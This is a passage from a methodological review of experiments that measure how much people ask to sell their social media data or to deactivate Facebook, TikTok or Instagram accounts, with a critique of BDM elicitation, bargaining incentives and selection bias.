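For example, if the effort costs $6 and each buyer adds 10 cents to that, the seller needs $6.10 from a single buyer but only 34 cents each from 25 buyers. Comparing the two prices would suggest that the marketplace had made this person willing to sell for 94% less, although their preferences had not changed. Also, researchers had offered the earlier amounts of $5 to $10, while participants had asked for the marketplace prices, and somebody who accepts an offer of $5 might have accepted $1.

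The marketplace also gave sellers a new reason to lower their asks, because a lower ask attracts more buyers. If 100 researchers had maximum prices spread evenly between $0.25 and $1, and sellers received their own ask from each buyer, as in the example, an ask of $0.40 would bring in $32 from 80 buyers, while $0.70 would bring in $28 from 40. The best ask then depends on how many buyers the participant expects at each price, and the instructions gave no information about this.

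### Which comparisons may survive

The asking prices are a poor guide to anyone's true minimum, but some differences in willingness to sell may still be informative. The researchers assigned participants to the selling groups at random, and all the groups read the same warning and the same kind of flawed example. The 6.8-point difference between the marketplace and the single buyer is therefore probably a real effect of the description, though the data are compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 13 points. But the marketplace also promised at least 25 times as much money for the same asking price, so the experiment can't separate the appeal of a marketplace from the appeal of more money. Given how much more money it was, 6.8 points seems small.

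People say yes more often when they read about payment than when they read about donation, but this doesn't show how many would complete a sale, which would require them to request their archive from X, run the tool and upload the result. In the second experiment, according to the questionnaire, the donation group was asked for its complete data without any mention of the tool, so comparing it with people who could sell cleaned data mixes the effects of payment and privacy.

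The differences in asking prices are less trustworthy than the differences in willingness to sell, even apart from the confusing examples and the enormous amounts, because only people who agreed to sell named a price. If the marketplace persuaded reluctant people to sell, and these people had higher minimums, it would have raised the average asking price without changing anyone's minimum.

Alizadeh and Gilardi describe their experiments as a proof of concept. They caution that the results may not apply to repeated trades between the same sellers and buyers, and need to be confirmed in a real marketplace.

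### Who receives the data

Döpper (2023), in *Eliciting the Willingness to Sell Data from Multiple Social Networks*, registered a plan for an online experiment that avoids several of these problems. Up to 400 participants would be able to sell data from their Facebook, Instagram and TikTok accounts under the BDM method, with prices from 0 to 30 euros. In the plan's example, a seller asks for 0 euros, the computer draws 10, and the seller receives 10 if the sale is carried out. Participants could repeat a practice round with feedback as often as they liked. A lottery would then select one in ten participants for a real sale.

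The plan also separates refusals from high asks. Participants who don't want to sell click a button to opt out, while those who want to sell must tick a box and confirm the lowest price they would accept. The price range still limits what can be learned from the asks, since someone with a minimum of 50 euros has no better choice than to opt out, just like someone who would not sell at any price. The registration contains no results.

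Döpper mainly asks whether people want a higher price for their data if the data go to a company. In one group, the data would stay with the researchers. In another, they would also go to an online retailer, and in a third, each data set would go to a different retailer. The retailers are real and would receive the data, so participants would have a reason to think about what a company might do with their data.

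*Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* reports an online experiment that solved the problem of ownership differently, by having participants create the data themselves. They answered a personality questionnaire and could then release the results, together with their identity, to randomly chosen people from the study in exchange for money. When participants were made aware that a recipient could profit by passing the data on to a third party, fewer were willing to sell, and those who were willing wanted more money. The risk that more people would see the data did not explain the effect, so people seem to mind somebody else profiting from their data.

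### Facebook data with a real upload

In *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) offered to buy a copy of everything in people's Facebook accounts, including photos and private messages. In the main sample, 4,149 American Facebook users recruited by YouGov passed a test on the BDM rule and stated the lowest price they would accept. Participants knew that they would be paid the random price, but not which prices were possible. The researchers checked that each upload was genuine by looking at the names, sizes and formats of its folders and files.

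The median ask was $750. Many people asked for less than $250, but at least a quarter asked for $10,000 or more. Collis and colleagues interpret the extremely high asks as refusals. Their participants had no separate way to refuse, so the median includes these refusals, whereas Alizadeh and Gilardi's participants could refuse without naming a price. The two studies also differed in the type of data, whether the price range was visible, and whether anyone bought anything. The gap between $750 and less than $2 is therefore very weak evidence of how much more people value their Facebook data than their posts on X.

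It is also unclear how carefully people chose between high amounts. Only 18 participants were selected to sell, and 14 of them uploaded their data and were paid. If offers above $500 never came up, somebody with a minimum of $600 lost nothing by typing $10,000. Collis and colleagues recognize that people may not believe in such high offers, and suggest cutting off the distribution at some amount and looking only at the share of people who asked for more. That share is meaningful as long as participants thought offers up to the cutoff were possible.

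After stating their first asking price, participants read one of two facts and could change their answer. Half learned that Facebook expected to earn about $400 per North American user over the next three years. The others learned that users affected by a privacy lawsuit in 2020 had received $400 each. Among people who had asked for less than $400, 53% changed their price, and nearly all of them raised it. People who had asked for more hardly reacted. The share of participants asking for at least $400 rose from 60.9% to 70.1%.

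In a separate check, 251 people were invited to change their asking price without any new information, and only 2.3% did. The facts therefore caused most of the changes. Collis and colleagues argue that anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have pulled high asking prices down toward $400.

But bargaining would produce the same one-sided pattern. Suppose somebody would sell their data for $100 and then learns that Facebook earns $400 from a user. Under the BDM rule, they should ask for more only if the news changes how much they mind selling. When bargaining, however, learning that buyers have more money is a good reason to raise a low price but not to cut a high one. Because the price range was hidden, participants might also have taken the $400 as a hint about the offers.

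The increase could still reflect a real change in people's minimums. Those who read about the lawsuit wrote more often about how sensitive their data were, and it may have made them think about how the data could be misused. Those who read about Facebook's earnings wrote more often about the value of their data. Some of them may have felt it was unfair to sell cheaply to someone who would profit, which is also a real preference. To separate this from bargaining, a researcher could give the same information to people selling a card with a fixed cash value, along with a true statement that buyers earn much more from each card. Anyone who then asked for more would be bargaining.

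### Sellers who can back out

In all of these online studies, sellers could change their minds. Collis and colleagues paid only the participants who uploaded their data and did not penalize the rest. An ethics committee would probably not let researchers force people to hand over their private messages, but letting sellers withdraw without penalty changes the incentives of the BDM method.

Suppose someone's true minimum for a month away from their account is $40, but they ask for only $10. If the drawn price is $25, they would normally have to give up the account for $15 less than the month is worth to them. If they can back out, they keep the account instead. If the drawn price is $60, they sell, just as they would have if they had asked for $40. The option to back out therefore removes the risk of asking for too little, but asking for too much can still make them miss a sale they would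 have wanted.

An honest ask is therefore still one of the best answers, but any lower ask is just as good. A seller who realized this could ask for nothing and decide whether to sell after seeing the price. The high asks in Collis and colleagues' study suggest that few people reasoned this way. Four of the 18 selected sellers did not upload their data, which may mean they had asked for less than their true minimum, or that uploading was too much trouble. Researchers can check for this problem by reporting the ask and the drawn price for everyone who backs out. If most of these sellers asked for very little and were offered only slightly more, their asks were probably not their true minimums.

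### Four weeks without an account

A social media account is easier to sell for a limited time than a copy of its data, because the seller gets the account back. *How much is social media worth?* reports second-price auctions in which people stated how much they would need to be paid to take a break from Facebook, and the winners had to take it. Collis and colleagues list Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) and Allcott and colleagues among recent studies that used the BDM method to value online services.

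The median user in Allcott and colleagues' study wanted $100 for four weeks without Facebook. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a median of $30 for four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. They suggest that Allcott and colleagues may have attracted more active users by recruiting through advertisements on Facebook.

Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed American college students. Each student chose between keeping their account and deactivating it for an offered amount, which went up or down until the researchers knew the student's minimum to within $20. The students read that anyone selected for the study would receive the computer's offer, not the lowest amount they had accepted. The researchers also asked whether demanding more money would affect the chance of being paid, and 87% answered correctly.

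The researchers told students in advance how they would check that accounts stayed inactive. They would visit each profile and require students to upload screenshots showing how much they had used the app. The screenshots were meant to catch anyone who switched to a second account.

| | Facebook data | TikTok break | Instagram break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the main analysis | 4,149 | 371 | 235 |
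| Check | Folders and files | Profile visits and screenshots | Profile visits and screenshots |
| Median ask | $750 | $30 | $30 |
| Mean ask | Depends on how refusals are counted | $55 | $47 |

The checks make the asks more credible but also change what the asks measure. Students had to reveal their account names and send screenshots, so their asks include payment for this trouble and loss of privacy, as Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge. If a student would give up TikTok for $25 but wants another $5 for the screenshots, the ask is $30.

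Only 57% of the students who used TikTok and 46% of those who used Instagram agreed to take part and provide their account name. Among the TikTok users who declined, 40% mentioned privacy and 32% the fear of missing out. Students who would miss their account most were probably more likely to decline, so the average price asked by those who remained is likely to be too low for students in general. Data sales have the same bias when people who refuse do not state a price, but here students left before they heard any offer.

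### When everyone else leaves too

Students wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok while everyone else stayed. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked how much the students would want if the other participants at their university were asked to leave in exchange for money. The average fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram, so part of an account's value comes from other people being on the platform.

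Finally, students chose between all participating students keeping their accounts and all of them, including the person choosing, deactivating. The average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 to have everyone leave, and the average Instagram user $6. Among TikTok users, 60% preferred everyone to leave even without being paid for it. A student can therefore honestly value an account at $55 when they would be the only one to leave, and still be willing to pay for everyone to leave together.

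One reason to doubt the comparison is that the questions allowed different ranges of answers: $0 to $200 in the first two and −$200 to $200 in the last. If people tended to answer near the middle of the range, this would raise the first two averages and move the last one toward zero. That could exaggerate the gap, but it can't explain why the last average was negative. Even when Bursztyn and colleagues made the extreme assumption that everyone who asked for no payment in the first question would have paid $210 to leave, the average for that question was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. When they asked the same questions about map apps, people on average wanted to be paid to have everyone give the apps up, so the format alone does not produce negative values.

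It is harder to tell whether students believed the collective break would happen. The researchers said they would carry it out if they could recruit more than two-thirds of the students at a university. At the universities in the sample, the company that recruited participants had on average only 7% of undergraduates on its panel, and no university reached the target. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their wording may come close to deception. Unlike the description of the X marketplace, it contained a true condition, and students in the Instagram and map surveys put the chance of meeting it at about 45% on average. As with partial payment, a student who believed the break might happen had a reason to answer honestly. Students who thought the break more likely did not value the platforms more highly, so disbelief probably did not cause the negative values.

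People who report a study's result can also mislabel the kind of price it measured. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) presents the $55 in a chart as the average willingness to pay for access to TikTok. But the $55 is what students would have to be paid to leave, which can be far more than they would pay to use the app.
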